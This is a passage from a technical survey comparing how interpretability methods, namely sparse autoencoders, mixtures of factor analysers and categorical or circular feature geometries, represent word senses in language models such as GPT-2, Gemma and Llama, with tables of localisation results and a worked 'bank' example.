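They also report that word form occupies a small, removable part of the space. They took the average difference between each of 62 words and its synonyms, found the main axes of these differences, and deleted 20 of the 3,072 dimensions in GPT-2. They say this shrank the gap between S_form and S_sense from 0.119 to 0.047. But they also say that S_form rose by 0.019 and S_sense fell by 0.054, which would widen the gap to 0.192. The figures agree only if the signs of both changes are reversed, so that S_form fell and S_sense rose.

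The evidence that a few specialised neurons encode sense is also mixed. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons differed strongly between senses, but a classifier using randomly chosen neurons still identified the sense 68.9% of the time. On the Wikipedia nouns, accuracy was 89.8% with the neurons that best distinguished senses, 88.3% with all neurons, and 83.6% with supposedly sense-blind ones. Sense information is evidently spread over many neurons, as one would expect if it lies along directions that don't line up with single coordinates.

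### A mixture of factor analysers

Shafran and colleagues describe the space with regions instead. Their model is a mixture of factor analysers, in which every region k has a centroid μ_k and a matrix W_k whose columns are a few directions of its own. A vector in the region is approximately

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z

where the numbers in z measure the offset along those directions. For the density of vectors at any point, the model adds up one bell-shaped Gaussian cloud per region:

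p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x | μ_k, W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ)

π_k is the share of vectors in region k, and N is a Gaussian density with the given centre and covariance. The term W_k W_kᵀ adds variance along the region's own directions, and Ψ adds independent noise to each coordinate. The probability that x belongs to region k is that region's term in the sum divided by the whole sum.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on vectors from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each region had ten directions, and each mixture was trained on 100 million unlabeled vectors. Some regions are narrow and cover a single token or phrase, while others are broad and cover a topic such as films. Most of Llama's regions are broad, but Gemma's become mostly narrow as the number of regions increases.

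In an evaluation called localisation, researchers look for the part of a vector that carries a particular piece of information. They change only that part and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. The first three tasks in the table concern facts about places, and the last concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. DAS learns the relevant directions from labelled examples.

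| Model and task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
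| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the autoencoder on every task, but not always because of its regions. A single factor analyser, which has one centre and no regions, did as well as the mixture on the facts about places. The single analyser scored only about 35% on answer position, so the regions matter there. For this evaluation, Shafran and colleagues trained small new mixtures on the benchmark's own training examples, which may explain part of the mixtures' lead over large published autoencoders.

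In the steering evaluation, a model's internal vectors were changed as it wrote, and another model rated whether the text expressed the intended concept and read fluently. Moving the vectors towards a centroid from the mixture gave a median score roughly twice that of the autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, apart from layer 8. Plain prompting scored higher than either method. Text steered with the mixture was usually a little less fluent, so its advantage over the autoencoders came from expressing the concept more strongly.

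When they instead added the centroid to the vector, as one does with an autoencoder's direction, the mean score on a separate sample fell from 0.24 to 0.124. They take this as support for treating centroids as locations. But a centroid also includes the component shared by all the model's vectors, and adding that component again could lower the score by itself. A fairer test would first subtract the overall average from the centroid.

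None of the experiments tests the senses of a single word. The closest evidence comes from narrow regions. In Gemma's region for "secure", one direction promotes words about passwords and email, and another promotes "fastened" and "attach". In its region for "developing", separate directions promote words about symptoms, countries and drugs. These examples suggest that two senses can share a region and differ along a direction inside it. A broad region might instead group the money sense of "bank" with other words about finance. Researchers could test this by assigning SemCor's labelled occurrences to the regions and counting how often two senses of a word fall in different ones.

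### "Bank" in an autoencoder and in a mixture

An autoencoder could store a money direction and a river direction, and the money direction could also be active for "loan". A mixture could instead store a centroid for each sense and a few directions of variation around it. The table compares the autoencoder from the earlier example with a simple mixture for the same word. The mixture's regions are equally common and have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The last column gives the mixture's density as a fraction of the density at a centroid.

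| Position of the occurrence | Activation of money and river features | Probability of money and river regions | Relative density |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 1.5), the money centroid | 2 and 0 | 99.99% and 0.01% | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 95% and 5% | 0.30 |
| (3, 3), halfway | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% | 0.21 |
| (5, 5) | 2.5 and 2.5 | 50% and 50% | 0.004 |
| (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 50% and 50% | 0.004 |

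An autoencoder can represent an occurrence with both senses, as in a pun, or with neither. The probabilities in a mixture always add up to 100%, so they don't distinguish these two cases, although the low density shows that both positions are unusual. A mixture might need a third region for a sentence in which a newspaper both fires its editor and gets wet.

The density at the halfway point is fairly low in this mixture, but Gaussian regions don't need gaps between them. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the density would be slightly higher halfway than at the centroids. So a mixture can fit the data even if the senses don't form clusters. An autoencoder doesn't model density, so it could fit senses with or without a gap between them.

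Directions and regions are also closely related. With two senses, finding the nearest centroid amounts to checking a vector's position along one direction, and a feature with a threshold marks out a region. Here, the money feature is active wherever the first coordinate exceeds 2.5, and the river feature wherever the second does. These two boundaries divide the plane into four parts, and within each part the rebuilt vector depends linearly on the original. Arora and colleagues similarly observed that sparse coding would become ordinary clustering if each word could use only one atom.

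In an autoencoder, the same money direction applies wherever the money feature is active, and all the borders between parts are flat. In a mixture, each region has its own directions, so borders can curve and regions don't have to be convex. A broad region can even surround a narrow one. The mixture takes more storage, since 32,000 regions with ten directions each need 352,000 vectors, compared with about 131,000 directions in the Llama autoencoder.

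### Categories and circles

Those who defend linear directions can accept that separating a word's senses may take more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues represent an attribute such as "is an animal" by a vector with a length as well as a direction. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird and fish, becomes a shape with one of these vectors at each corner, so each corner is a location as well as a direction. Three senses of "bank" could form a triangle in the same way.

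Park and colleagues found support for this geometry in Gemma and Llama 3, using categories from WordNet. However, they measured the vectors that a model uses to score possible next tokens. Each token has only one such vector, so "bank" has the same vector for all its senses, and the results don't show how its occurrences are arranged.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues challenge single directions more strongly in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025). They found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year too. Changing a vector's position on the circle changed the model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A line can't represent this, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday.

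Word senses don't necessarily need multidimensional features. Engels and colleagues exclude features that can be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The two unrelated senses of "bank" almost never occur together, so they would count as two one-dimensional features even if they span a plane. Related senses, such as those of "newspaper", are better candidates for a multidimensional feature because one occurrence of the word can involve several of them to different degrees.

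Later designs bring the two approaches closer together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites work on hierarchical autoencoders and on block-sparse autoencoders, which switch whole groups of directions on or off together. Like a region of a mixture, a block has several directions of its own, and a vector either uses it or doesn't. The main remaining difference is that an occurrence of a word can use several blocks at once, whereas a mixture treats it as belonging to one region.
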